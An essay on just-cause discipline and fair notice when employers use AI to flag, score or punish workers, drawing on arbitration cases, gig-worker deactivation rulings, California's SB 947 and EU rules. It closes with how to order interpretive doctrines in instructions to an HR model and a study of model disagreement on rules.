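The employee must have been able to learn the rule. Daugherty required the company to have communicated it orally or in writing, and accepted a booklet of shop rules. Under New York City's fast-food law, one factor is whether the worker "knew or should have known" the rule, which may be easier for the employer to prove. Suppose a restaurant bans charging e-bikes in the stockroom but announces this only on a web page that it never mentions to the staff. The restaurant would fail Daugherty's test. It might argue under the city's law that employees should have checked the page, but that argument would be weak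 because nobody had told them to.

An employee also needs to know the likely penalty. Someone may make a personal call at work if she expects a mild reprimand, but not if she knows she could lose her job. X's foremen complained about his tags without mentioning discipline. On the last evening, the assistant superintendent warned him of the penalty he faced.

The rule must also be clear enough to follow. Daugherty's questions don't address clarity separately, but a warning is of little use if the employee can't tell what to avoid. A ban on "unprofessional conduct" gives little notice that a sarcastic reply in the team chat could lead to a suspension. A manager can give that notice by telling the employee that such replies count as unprofessional conduct and what will happen if she sends another. The employer doesn't have to rewrite the handbook first, but other employees won't have received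 the same notice.

Finally, an employer that has tolerated a breach must announce a change before it starts punishing people for it. Mittenthal imagined a plant that had always overlooked lateness of less than five minutes. When lateness became extremely common, managers disciplined a few employees without telling anyone that the policy had changed. Mittenthal doubted that they had just cause, but said they could take reasonable disciplinary action once they had announced that they would no longer ignore lateness. Daugherty gave similar advice to companies that had been lax about their rules.

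A New York court applied a related idea to unemployment benefits in *In re the Claim of Mazzella* (1976). A state board had treated a dismissal as the worker's own fault because the worker knew the company's rules. But the worker had testified, without contradiction, that the company had not enforced the rule in question for years, and the court reasoned that such a practice would waive the rule. Knowing a written rule is therefore not always enough to make a dismissal the worker's fault, because employees also learn from which violations their managers ignore.

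Fair notice doesn't require identical penalties. In another of Mittenthal's examples, a plant had suspended long-serving employees for two to five weeks for fighting. It then dismissed a recently hired man who, without any justification, had started a fight. Mittenthal thought the earlier leniency shouldn't prevent the dismissal, because the employer had good reasons to be lenient with the others.

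### Conduct anyone knows is wrong

Daugherty didn't require employers to announce rules against offenses such as theft, drinking on the job and insubordination, which are so serious that any employee should expect heavy punishment for them. Without this exception, a cashier who stole from the till could contest the punishment because the handbook didn't mention theft.

The exception is easier to justify for the rule than for the penalty, because everyone knows that stealing is wrong but some employees would not expect to lose their jobs over a minor theft. In a reply to Dunsford, the management lawyer Robert Mignin argued that arbitrators should defer to each employer's standards. He observed that a warehouse might dismiss someone for taking nuts and bolts worth a few cents, while a large factory might impose a milder penalty for the theft of a nail or some scrap. But if standards differ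 that much, an employee who moves from the factory to the warehouse needs notice of the stricter one.

### Vague laws and vague work rules

American constitutional law imposes a similar requirement on criminal statutes. Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, a criminal law is invalid if ordinary people can't tell what it prohibits, or if it is so vague that the police can enforce it as they please. In *Papachristou v. City of Jacksonville* (1972), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida ordinance that made it a crime to be a "habitual loafer" or to wander about without a lawful purpose.

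The concern about arbitrary enforcement also applies at work. A manager can use a rule against "a bad attitude" to punish anyone who is unpopular. But the constitutional doctrine doesn't bind private employers. A court that finds a criminal law too vague may strike it down for everyone, whereas an arbitrator who finds a lack of fair notice usually cancels or reduces one employee's penalty and leaves the rule in place. Under the *Stericycle* test for work rules, the labor board can invalidate the rule itself, much as a court can strike down a vague criminal law.

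Employers also need some general wording, since nobody can list every way to do a job badly. The Supreme Court accepted this for federal employees in *Arnett v. Kennedy* (1974), when it upheld a statute that allowed dismissal "for such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service". That phrase would be too vague to define a crime. An employer can make up for general wording by giving a specific warning before it punishes anyone, and many employees can ask a supervisor what a rule covers.

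### Limiting punishment without settling the meaning

Contra proferentem also protects people from a drafter's unclear wording, but it does so by choosing a meaning, while fair notice only limits punishment. In the meal claim, suppose the finance team decides that "day" means a 24-hour period and accuses the employee of claiming $35 too much. Under contra proferentem, the company would owe her the $35. Under fair notice alone, it could refuse to pay but could not fairly discipline her for asking, because the company had not told her in the handbook that an overnight trip counted as one day. If the company announces its reading and she claims two daily caps again, she can no longer say she had no warning.

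The wire cleaner's case shows that an employee can have a plausible argument about meaning but a poor one about notice. The company's booklet described a system of three written notices within 12 months, with suspension or discharge after the third. The union argued that all three had to be for the same offense, whereas X's two formal notices were for absences. Daugherty rejected this because the booklet did not say so and was not part of the collective agreement. A reader who found the booklet ambiguous and applied contra proferentem might have sided with the union, since the company wrote the booklet. But X could hardly claim he lacked notice, because his second written warning threatened further action after a warning "for any Reason", and a manager had told him the night before that he could lose his job.

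Keeping the two questions separate is particularly useful when a generous reading would put someone at risk. The factory that requires goggles "in the work area" can decide that the walkway beside the machines counts and require goggles there from now on, without punishing the employee who took hers off yesterday. Similarly, an employer with an unclear harassment policy can tell an employee to stop sending a colleague unwelcome messages, even if the policy was too vague to justify a suspension for the earlier ones. The colleague may reasonably feel that the first offense went unpunished, a drawback of fair notice that the employer could have avoided with a clearer policy.

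## AI-assisted discipline judged by just-cause standards

An AI system can flag conduct that may break a rule, recommend a penalty, or impose one. A truck camera that detects a driver rolling through a stop sign and sends the clip to a supervisor only flags the conduct. If it attaches a draft warning, it also recommends a penalty, and if it sends the warning straight to the driver, it imposes one. An employer that needs just cause has to defend the penalty in all three cases, but the more the employer leaves to software, the less human judgment it can offer in its defense.

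A company's description of its system may not accurately reflect which of these the system does. A manager who approves 300 recommended warnings in an afternoon has in effect left the decisions to the AI. Even a flag can work as a penalty if the system locks the employee out of work until somebody reviews the flag.

### A truck driver in Ontario and a courier in Canberra

Waste Management Canada installed AI-equipped cameras in its collection trucks in 2018. When the AI detected an event such as sudden braking or a phone call, it saved a 12-second clip. An outside company checked the clip for a violation, and a supervisor then watched it with the driver as coaching, not discipline. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario worker fired for refusal to participate in safety coaching process*, one driver, who had worked 26 years without discipline, refused to watch footage of himself and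 swore at managers. The company dismissed him after several warnings.

An arbitrator upheld a driver's dismissal because of his refusals and outbursts, not the driving the AI had flagged. But the arbitrator also noted that he had set off the system six times in 30 days, and took this as a sign that his behavior was unlikely to change.

Software had a much larger role in the case of Umair Ayyub, a courier who had made more than 5,800 deliveries for Uber Eats in Canberra. In July 2025 the company deactivated his account because his satisfaction rating was below 85 percent. Automated messages warned him and told him that he faced deactivation. Staff in the Philippines or India then reviewed his reply but could consider only five prescribed matters, which did not include his explanations about parking, traffic and apartment buildings.

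In April 2026 three members of the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, found Ayyub's deactivation unfair and ordered Uber Eats to reinstate him, as HRD's *Uber Eats ordered to reinstate driver as automated dismissal fails Fair Work* reports. They applied a code that has protected gig workers since a 2024 reform rather than a just-cause standard, but the two involve similar questions. Two earlier Commission decisions had accepted the 85 percent threshold. The drivers in those cases represented themselves, while Ayyub had a union and a lawyer.

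### Readings that nobody could foresee

Uber Eats introduced its threshold in late 2024 but didn't tell Ayyub about it until February 2025, and it counted ratings he had received before then. It also never disclosed that it combined a running average with a separate requirement for the last ten rated trips. After his final warning, his rating for the new period reached 85.7 percent, but the older ratings kept his overall score too low.

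An AI that applies a vague rule can create a hidden threshold that nobody chose. Suppose a handbook bans "excessive" personal calls, and a model trained on old warnings flags everyone who spends more than 22 minutes a day on them. An employee can't learn the limit from her supervisor, because the supervisor doesn't know it. To give fair notice, the company would have to work out how the AI reads the rule, announce that reading, and punish only later breaches. If nobody can state the reading in a sentence or two, the company can't announce it and should treat the flags as a reason to talk to people. The company would also have to check the AI's reading again after each model update.

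Managers apply vague rules unpredictably too. But people who work for a strict manager usually find out fairly quickly.

Search tools can also make an obscure rule look better known than it is. Amazon's Australian delivery drivers must not enter customers' homes, even if the customer's notes invite them in. In the Fair Work Commission case *Gopal Bandameeda v Amazon Commercial Services Pty Ltd* (2025), that rule was the second bullet point under "Other safety requirements" in a ten-page document, which drivers reached through a link on the last page of their terms. An AI can find the rule in a second, even though a driver may never have seen it.

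### From occasional to complete enforcement

Suppose a warehouse allows 15-minute breaks and dismisses employees after three written warnings in a year. If supervisors notice about one overlong break in ten and issue a warning each time, an employee would get her third warning after about 30 long breaks. If an AI starts checking every badge record, she would get it after three, perhaps in the same week, even though the written rule and penalties haven't changed.

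Whether she can complain of unfair surprise depends on why enforcement was patchy. If supervisors saw the long breaks and allowed them, the company must announce the change before it punishes anyone, as with the tolerated lateness in Mittenthal's example. If the supervisors didn't notice, the company never accepted the breaks, and the employee was taking a chance. The badge records look the same either way, so someone has to ask the supervisors.

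Even if the company has not tolerated breaches in the past, it should reconsider its penalties. Three warnings may have been a sensible limit when supervisors noticed breaches only after they had become habits. Warnings are also supposed to give people a chance to improve, so the AI should count a new breach only if it happened after the employee received the previous warning. Otherwise it could issue all three warnings at once from a month of old records.

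The Ontario driver claimed that a former manager had not made him watch footage of himself. If that is true, the company properly ended the former manager's leniency. A supervisor told him he had to watch the footage, the company repeated this in writing, and a manager warned him that he would lose his job if he kept refusing.

### Whether anyone investigated

Both the Ontario company and Uber Eats had people review the AI's output, but only the Ontario reviewers looked at what had happened. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal made a similar distinction in 2023. Uber had accused four drivers, three in Britain and one in Portugal, of fraud and deactivated their accounts. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* notes that three of the four messages gave no details of the alleged breach and that Uber called its decisions final. European data protection law restricts solely automated decisions that seriously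 affect someone, and Uber argued that its staff had been involved. The court found that the staff's reviews were only symbolic, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

The drivers were asking Uber for information about their data, so the ruling does not establish whether they had committed fraud or whether Uber had a good reason to drop them. It led to penalties in October 2023, when an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to explain the firings, plus €4,000 for each further day, as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023) reports.

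An employer can also hold a review too quickly for it to matter. In the Amazon case, a customer complained that Gopal Bandameeda had left a package inside the house. Amazon gave him 48 hours to respond but sent the final notice after 21. He had replied within two hours and offered two people Amazon could call, but it called neither. He said a man inside had told him to bring the package in, and the customer had mentioned that someone else might have been home. Amazon's witness at the hearing knew about parts of the review only second-hand. The Commission found the deactivation unfair and ordered Amazon to reactivate him and pay his lost earnings.

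That case began with a complaint rather than an AI, but software makes the same haste easy to repeat because it can send a final notice at any hour to any number of people.

Employers can pass this scrutiny. In February 2026 a deputy president of the Commission found that Uber had followed the code when it deactivated a driver after four complaints, according to FairWorkMate's *the Applicant v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2026). However, the case then went to appeal.

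A company could test its reviewers by adding a few flags it knows to be wrong. If they approve those too, they aren't checking the flags properly. The overall share of flags they reject is less informative, because a low share could also mean the AI is usually right.

### Answering a score

An AI system can catch most fraud and still be wrong about most of the claims it flags. Suppose employees file 10,000 expense claims a month and 100 are fraudulent. The system catches 90 of those but also flags 2 percent of the honest claims, or 198. Only 90 of its 288 flags, or 31 percent, are then correct, although the supplier could truthfully advertise that it catches 90 percent of fraud. A flag from this system justifies reviewing the claim, but it is weak grounds for discipline.

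A score such as 87 out of 100 also gives the employee nothing specific to deny, whereas she could answer an accusation that she claimed for dinner on a night when she was at home, perhaps by producing a hotel bill. WageIndicator's *April 2023* records that drivers in a related Amsterdam case against the ride-hailing company Ola asked for the "fraud probability score" it used. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands*, the court held that neither Uber nor Ola could rely on trade secrets to withhold drivers' data from them.

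Ayyub's rating had the same weakness. Customers and merchants could give a thumbs up or a thumbs down, but only 7.2 percent of deliveries received either. If that share held for his work, his last 100 ratings, 20 of them negative, covered roughly 1,400 deliveries. Nine of the negative ratings had no explanation. One merchant complained that Ayyub had no delivery bag, but Ayyub testified, without contradiction, that he always used one.

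The problem also arises when people make the complaints. In the Fair Work Commission's *Zeeshan Aslam Khan v Portier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2026), Uber Eats had removed a courier over alleged sexual misconduct. The tribunal ordered his return, noting that the company had not given him enough information about the complaints. Protecting the people who complained is a good reason to withhold their names, but a much weaker reason to withhold what the courier allegedly did.

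Computer records are strong evidence when they show something definite. An Australian database manager lost his claim after his employer's systems showed almost no activity in hours he had recorded as work, according to Employment Law Worldview's *Working from Home or Hardly Working*. His manager had checked the logs because the employee kept joining online meetings late. Records can also support a dismissal even if some entries are disputed. In March 2026 an American arbitrator upheld a mechanic's dismissal under a negotiated attendance points system, although the union alleged clerical errors, because the evidence showed enough valid points without the disputed ones, as Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) reports. An employer can defend discipline based on an AI's score in this way only if it can identify the incidents behind the score and prove each one.

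British employment tribunals ask whether the employer genuinely believed that the employee was guilty and had reasonable grounds for the belief. Rhodes and Hornsey (2026), in *Generative AI and dismissal*, argue that a language model cannot form a belief, so a manager who lets a model assess guilt may not have formed a belief either. They would let managers use AI only after the decision, to help draft the letter. This is a law firm's advice, not a ruling, and it seems stricter than fairness requires. A manager who uses an AI to find the relevant receipts and then reads them can still form a belief, though this is less clear for a manager who reads only the AI's summary.

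Rhodes and Hornsey also warn that a tribunal may see the prompts. If a manager typed "write a letter dismissing her for fraud" before hearing the employee's side, the employer will struggle to argue that the hearing was fair.

### Equal treatment and the right penalty

An AI can apply the same standard to everyone and still treat some people unfairly. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls for the health care company Kaiser Permanente, told Johnson (*On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, 2026) that because her voice is hoarse, she has struggled with software that scores her empathy. The software may well score every worker's tone by the same method, but that method suits some voices better than others.

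Mitigating facts are often missing from personnel data. Arbitrators in the Minnesota study reduced many penalties because of a good record or long service, which a personnel system stores, but also because of provocation or good faith, which it usually doesn't. An AI should therefore not recommend a penalty until someone has asked the employee for an explanation. The explanation helps only if reviewers are allowed to use it, which they weren't in Ayyub's account of parking in Canberra.

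The order in which a manager sees the evidence and the system's recommendation may matter too. A manager who first sees "recommended: final warning" will probably start from that penalty and look for reasons to change it. The system could show the evidence and the employee's reply first, ask the manager for a provisional penalty, and only then show its recommendation and the penalties in similar cases. If the provisional and recommended penalties differ, the manager should explain why, whichever one the company adopts.

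### The employer's case for using AI

A camera records every driver's missed stop signs, while supervisors watch some drivers more than others. Waste Management also had supervisors observe drivers in person but considered this less effective because drivers knew when someone was watching.

Good records also help honest employees. A dated clip can clear a driver wrongly accused by another motorist, and a union can use three years of recorded penalties to show that the company treated one member more harshly than others. An employer that flags small problems early may be able to correct them through coaching before anyone needs a warning.

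An arbitrator in Quebec accepted much of this argument in August 2025. He or she found that safety justified the bus company Coach Canada's use of AI to detect tailgating, phone use and similar incidents. But Canadian HR Reporter's *Quebec court draws hard line between legal and illegal employee monitoring* notes that the arbitrator banned live streaming of drivers and unrestricted access to their footage, because the company couldn't show that these features helped prevent incidents. Each affected driver received C$100. Employers therefore can't justify every recording by saying it might be useful later.

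Managers can also reintroduce favoritism after the AI flags a breach. If an AI flags ten people for the same breach and a manager excuses four, the result may be no fairer than it was without the AI, though it will look more objective. The company should record excused flags, and the reasons for excusing them, as carefully as it records penalties.

### The law in December 2026

In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 7, a bill to regulate employers' use of AI in decisions about staff. HR Dive quotes his objection to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that used "even the most innocuous tools". The bill's sponsor returned with a narrower version, SB 947, which dropped the requirement that employers notify workers in advance. Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves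 No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) described it as the first such law in the country.

The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss anyone. An employer that relies primarily on one must have a person corroborate the decision, and must drop the system's output if that person can't corroborate it or finds it misleading. The employee must receive written notice that the employer relied primarily on the system, with the name or contact details of someone who can explain more. She can also ask for a description of her data that the system used.

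An employer might try to avoid these duties by claiming that it relied on the AI only a little. The law partly prevents this. Once an employee shows that the employer used such a system to make the decision, the employer has to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The corroboration requirement is the weakest part, because the reviewer may use the same data that produced the output, so a second look at a misleading record can satisfy it. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, though courts can also award damages. A union can waive the law in a collective agreement that provides its own protection against algorithmic management.

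SB 947 does not introduce a just-cause standard, so an at-will employer in California can still dismiss someone for a poor reason, as long as it checks its AI's output first.

The European Union's Platform Work Directive gives people who find work through apps the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). Member states had to write it into national law by December 2, 2026, but only four met the deadline (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, 2026). The directive does not cover an office worker whose employer questions her expenses, but the data protection rules from the Uber cases do apply to her.

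The EU's AI Act treats AI that monitors employees' performance or helps decide on dismissals as high-risk. Employers will have to inform affected workers and assign competent people to oversee the system. An amendment postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### The meal claim as an accusation

Suppose the company's AI reads "day" in the meal policy as a 24-hour period. It flags the employee's $95 claim as $35 over the cap and ten days late. It also finds two earlier overnight trips on which she claimed under two daily caps, gives her an "expense abuse" score of 87 out of 100, and recommends a written warning. A manager applying the just-cause tests would find little to support the warning.

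| Test | What the manager would find |
|---|---|
| Notice | The handbook doesn't define "day" or set a penalty for late claims, and nobody had warned her about either |
| Investigation | Nobody has asked her why she claimed more than $60 or filed late |
| Proof | Her dates, times and receipts are accurate, so nothing suggests that she tried to deceive anyone |
| Equal treatment | The company has paid other claims up to day 45, and nobody has checked how it treated colleagues' overnight trips |
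| Penalty | A warning would punish her for a reasonable reading of the company's own words |

The company should drop the warning and remove the flag from whatever data the AI uses. If the flag stays, her next claim will start with a higher score because of an accusation the company has withdrawn.

The answer would change if Tuesday's receipt came from a restaurant near her home and someone had altered the time from 7 p.m. to noon. The meaning of "day" would then hardly matter, because everyone knows that falsifying a receipt is wrong. The manager would still have to show her the receipt and listen to her explanation before deciding.

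If the company is in California and issues the warning after July 2027, the original mistake may still go unnoticed under SB 947. A reviewer could check the two receipts, confirm that they total $95 for a 23-hour trip, and conclude that the AI was right. The employee could obtain a description of her data, and all of that data would be correct. But the law doesn't expressly require the company to tell her that the AI read "day" as 24 hours, the only point she would want to dispute.

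## Which doctrine comes first, and how to instruct an AI to follow the order

Interpretation doctrines can give different answers to the same claim. Suppose the company in the meal claim has paid for 80 earlier overnight trips, always under a single $60 cap, and its staff knew this. Past practice then supports reading "day" as a 24-hour period, so the employee gets $60. Contra proferentem supports the calendar day, so she gets $95. An AI told to apply both doctrines, but not which comes first, could justify either payment.

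### How the law ranks its sources

American commercial law ranks four sources of meaning. Under section 1-303(e) of the Uniform Commercial Code, as published by the New York State Senate, express terms prevail over course of performance, which prevails over course of dealing, which prevails over trade usage. This order gives more weight to evidence closer to the agreement in dispute. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, reproduced with its official comments in Open Casebook's *Contract Law*, applies the same order to contracts in general.

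The ranking matters only when the sources conflict, and courts must first read them as consistent wherever that is reasonable. In one of the Restatement's examples, a contract for horsemeat scraps requires at least 50 percent protein, and both parties know that the trade treats 49.5 percent as 50. The usage explains the number, so there is no conflict. In another example, a restaurant's lease makes the tenant pay for "fuel", which in the local trade includes electricity. But the lease also says that the tenant will install a separate meter and pay for the electricity if he puts in an electric range. That clause would be pointless if he already had to pay for electricity, so the text prevails over the usage.

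An AI should therefore not rely only on the text just because the text ranks highest. According to the comments, the parties' conduct is "often the strongest evidence of their meaning". But conduct can also be mistaken. Several railroads agreed to share costs on a "wheelage basis" but for years divided them by stock ownership. Because stock ownership has so little to do with wheels, the payments were not evidence of what "wheelage" meant.

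The Restatement also gives more weight to specific terms than to general ones, and to separately negotiated terms than to standard ones. If a company promises a field engineer $80 a day for meals in a letter, the letter should prevail over the handbook's $60. The exact cap should prevail over the onboarding slide, which says only that the company covers meals.

Contra proferentem normally comes last, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Lamps Plus*. *Joyner v. Adams*, a 1987 North Carolina case in Open Casebook's *Interpretation*, shows what can go wrong if a judge uses it too early. A developer owed extra rent if he had not developed all of a landowner's lots by a deadline. One lot had water and sewer lines but no building. The trial judge found that the two sides had understood the requirement differently, read it against the developer as the drafter, and awarded the landowner $93,695.75.

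The appeals court reversed the award. Both sides were experienced and had negotiated the clause closely, and there was no evidence that the developer had chosen the words. The trial judge had also failed to ask whether either side knew, or had reason to know, what the other meant. If only one side did, the other side's meaning prevails, whoever wrote the clause. An AI should ask this before it interprets any wording against the drafter.

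Filling a gap requires a different method, because there may be no meaning to find. Under section 204 of the Restatement, a court supplies a missing essential term that is reasonable in the circumstances. According to the comments, judges should follow community standards of fairness instead of imagining what the parties would have agreed to. A language model that fills a gap by predicting what the employer would have written does not follow this approach.

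### Checks outside the ranking

Reasonable expectations and fair notice limit what a company may do to somebody even when it reads its rule correctly, so they don't belong in the ranking. A definition hidden in a glossary may be clear but still unfair to enforce, and an employee who misread "day" may lose $35 without deserving a warning. An AI should run both checks after it has settled on a reading, and neither should change the reading it records.

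### The meal claim, step by step

A handbook is not a sale of goods and may not be a contract at all, so the company is using the ranking only by analogy. Payments to colleagues are also not strictly a course of performance, which requires conduct between the same parties. But under section 211(2) of the Restatement, courts should read a standard-form contract the same way for everyone in a similar position, so it seems reasonable to let the employee rely on how the company has treated others under the same sentence.

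| Step | What the AI finds | Payments still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the deadline | Day 40 is late, but the handbook states no penalty | $0, $60 or $95 |
| Conduct on late claims | The company has paid claims up to day 45 for three years | $60 or $95 |
| Text of "day" | A calendar day and a 24-hour period are both ordinary meanings | $60 or $95 |
| Conduct on "day" | No record of how the company treated other overnight trips | $60 or $95 |
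| Knowledge of the other side's meaning | Nothing shows that either side had reason to know | $60 or $95 |
| Contra proferentem | The company wrote the handbook | $95 |

If "must be filed within 30 days" is a condition of payment, a strict reader rejects the claim at the first step, without considering what "day" means.

The company's past payments of late claims can support this claim in two ways. If the handbook doesn't state a penalty for lateness, the payments show how the company fills that gap without contradicting the text. If the handbook does make late claims void, the payments conflict with the text, and the text takes priority. But section 1-303(f) allows a course of performance to show that a party has waived a term. The company would then owe the money on this claim and could enforce the deadline on later trips after giving notice. Both arguments assume a consistent record. If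 the company has refused a third of late claims for no clear reason, a person should decide.

The late payments don't help interpret "day", since a company can be relaxed about deadlines and strict about caps. Trade usage doesn't help either, because nobody has proved that one exists. The 30-day deadline counts calendar days, but that favors $95 only slightly. The last $35 therefore depends on contra proferentem.

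Small changes in the facts would settle the meaning of "day" before contra proferentem was needed. If a team leader had told travelers before the trip that they had $60 for each date, the company would have had reason to know how they understood the word, and the employee would get $95. If the company had paid for the 80 trips under one cap, she would get $60. But if the staff had not known about those trips, the company could not fairly use them against her, because the Restatement gives no weight to self-serving conduct by one side alone.

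Section 211(2) also supports using one meaning for everybody, including the colleague who would receive $10 less under the calendar-day reading.

### Measuring disagreement between readers

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested whether instructions like these make language models agree. They adapted 56 rules from an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution for its models. They then asked five open models whether chatbot responses in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

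The researchers treated the models as a panel of reasonable interpreters and measured their disagreement with entropy. If a share *p* of the readers gives each answer, the entropy is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, in bits. Ten readers who all agree have an entropy of 0, and a five-to-five split gives 1 bit. A split of 6 to 4 gives 0.97 bits:

−(0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4) = 0.44 + 0.53 = 0.97

A split of 9 to 1 gives 0.47, so a single dissenter produces almost half the maximum. A split of 6 to 4 gives nearly the same value as an even split.

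He and colleagues first tried interpretive constraints, which are instructions in the prompt to read a rule in a particular way. They tested a narrow reading, a broad reading and ten readings based on canons for interpreting statutes, using 5,000 conversations and the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. For every rule, entropy was highest or close to highest without any such instruction. Many canons helped with a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with a rule about desiring humanity's benefit.

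They then tried rule refinement, which means rewriting the rule itself. One model acted as 12 readers by applying the 12 ways of reading to each rule, while a smaller model proposed new wordings to make the readers agree. On the same 5,000 conversations, average entropy for five rules fell from between 0.27 and 0.41 to between 0.02 and 0.10. The largest fall, from 0.413 to 0.033, was for a rule about minimizing "overall threats to humanity". One dissenter among the 12 readers in every conversation would produce an average of 0.413, but so would an even split in 41 percent of conversations and unanimity in the rest. An employer that measures entropy should therefore look at individual cases as well as the average.

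These models were fairly small, and newer ones may agree more often. All 12 readers in the rewriting experiment were the same model with different instructions, so they probably shared its blind spots.

### Why agreement is not correctness

One of the rewritten rules originally required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture and similar abuses, but the new version only forbids responses that "promote or condone" them. Readers can agree more easily about the new rule partly because it requires less. Most of the seven people who reviewed the selected rewrites saw no substantial change in meaning, but He and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that a rewrite preserves what the rule's author intended.

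An employer could do the same to its meal policy. If it changed "per day" to "per 24 hours", every reader would agree on $60 and the entropy would fall to zero, but the employee would lose $35. A canon in the prompt can have this effect without any change to the handbook. All ten runs may approve $60 if the employer tells its AI to read benefits narrowly, or $95 if it tells the AI to read doubts against the drafter. Entropy is zero in both cases, so the employer can't use it to decide which canon is fair.

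Leaving out the canon isn't neutral either, because all five models in the experiment leaned towards broad readings when they had no instruction. Reading a meal allowance broadly helps employees, but doing the same with "unprofessional conduct" exposes more of them to discipline.

### What AI developers tell their models

Developers of the underlying models have their own rules for handling unclear instructions. Anthropic's constitution, a public statement of how its Claude models should behave, calls a business that deploys the model an "operator" and the people it serves "users". For an HR assistant, the employer is the operator and the employee is the user.

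*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) tells the model to look for the most plausible interpretation of what people want, neither too literal nor too liberal, and to ask if a request is genuinely ambiguous. If an operator's instruction seems odd but could have a legitimate business reason, the model should generally follow it. If an instruction fails to anticipate a situation, the model should consider what the operator would most plausibly want. For example, if an operator requires "formal English" and a user writes in French, the model might reply formally in both languages, because the operator may have cared about formality or about English.

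If the operator's and user's wishes really conflict, the model should usually follow the operator's. But an operator can't tell the model to deceive users or withhold information in ways that damage their interests. The model should also always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so they can seek help elsewhere.

OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models should use good judgment where their instructions are silent, while staying faithful to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version updates the chain of command for resolving conflicts and adds a subsection on using context to understand what people intend. Developers direct an application within limits set by OpenAI, and users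 direct the work within limits set by the developer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI's earlier *Model Spec* (2025) illustrates the danger of misunderstanding with the example of a user who asks for a tidier desktop and loses every file on it.

| Problem | Contract law | The developers' documents |
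|---|---|---|
| Unclear wording | What the other side could reasonably understand | What the person giving the instruction most plausibly meant |
| Conflict between sources | The source closest to the agreement prevails | The instruction with more authority behind it usually prevails |
| Doubt that remains | Decide against the drafter | Ask, or give the business the benefit of the doubt (Anthropic) |

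The developers' approach makes sense for instructions to an agent. Users often can't see an operator's prompt, so they can't rely on its wording. But employees can read a handbook, and they spend their own money based on what it says. If an employer pastes the handbook into the same prompt as its instructions, the model may give the employer the benefit of the doubt about both and pay $60.

Asking for clarification also works differently in an HR chat because the employer usually isn't in the conversation and the employee, who wants $95, has a stake in the answer. The AI needs a way to ask whoever is responsible for the policy.

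The employer can resolve most of this by telling the model which text is an instruction, which is a policy, and how to read the policy. Under the developers' rules, the model should then normally follow the employer's directions, even if they require reading the handbook against the employer.

### Writing the order into the instructions

A company should state an order for each type of document, because a supplier's terms and a handbook need different ones. For the meal policy, the instructions might be:

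1. Read the whole policy, in the version that applied when the trip began.
2. Use past decisions by people, and explanations the company gave to staff, to understand the policy. Don't use records against an employee who couldn't have known about them.
3. If the company has consistently accepted late claims, accept similar ones until it announces a change.
4. If two reasonable readings remain, choose the one that is better for employees generally and use it for everyone.
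5. Don't recommend discipline for a reading that an employee could reasonably have held.

To check that the model follows the order, the company should change one fact at a time. If the company adds the 80 trips that staff knew about and the model still pays $95, the model is probably skipping to the fourth instruction.

For each decision, the AI should log the disputed words, the readings it considered, the documents it used and the step that settled the question. The entry for the meal claim could read: "I accepted the late filing because of past payments. 'Day' was unclear, so I resolved it in employees' favor. I paid $95; under the other reading, I would have paid $60."

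The company also has to decide which cases go to a person. It could put each disputed question to several models, in several wordings, and refer the case if the entropy of the answers exceeds 0.5 bits. A split of 9 to 1 would go through automatically, but a split of 8 to 2, at 0.72 bits, would not. For a $20,000 bonus, one differing answer might be enough to refer the case.

The models should do this before they see the fourth instruction. Otherwise they may all answer $95 because of the tie-breaker, and the company won't learn that its policy is unclear. Once the company has recorded the split, it can still let the tie-breaker settle small claims automatically. It should also send a random sample of unanimous answers to a person, since the models can all make the same mistake. Reviewers need the same written order as the AI, or the employee's payment will depend on who reviews the claim.
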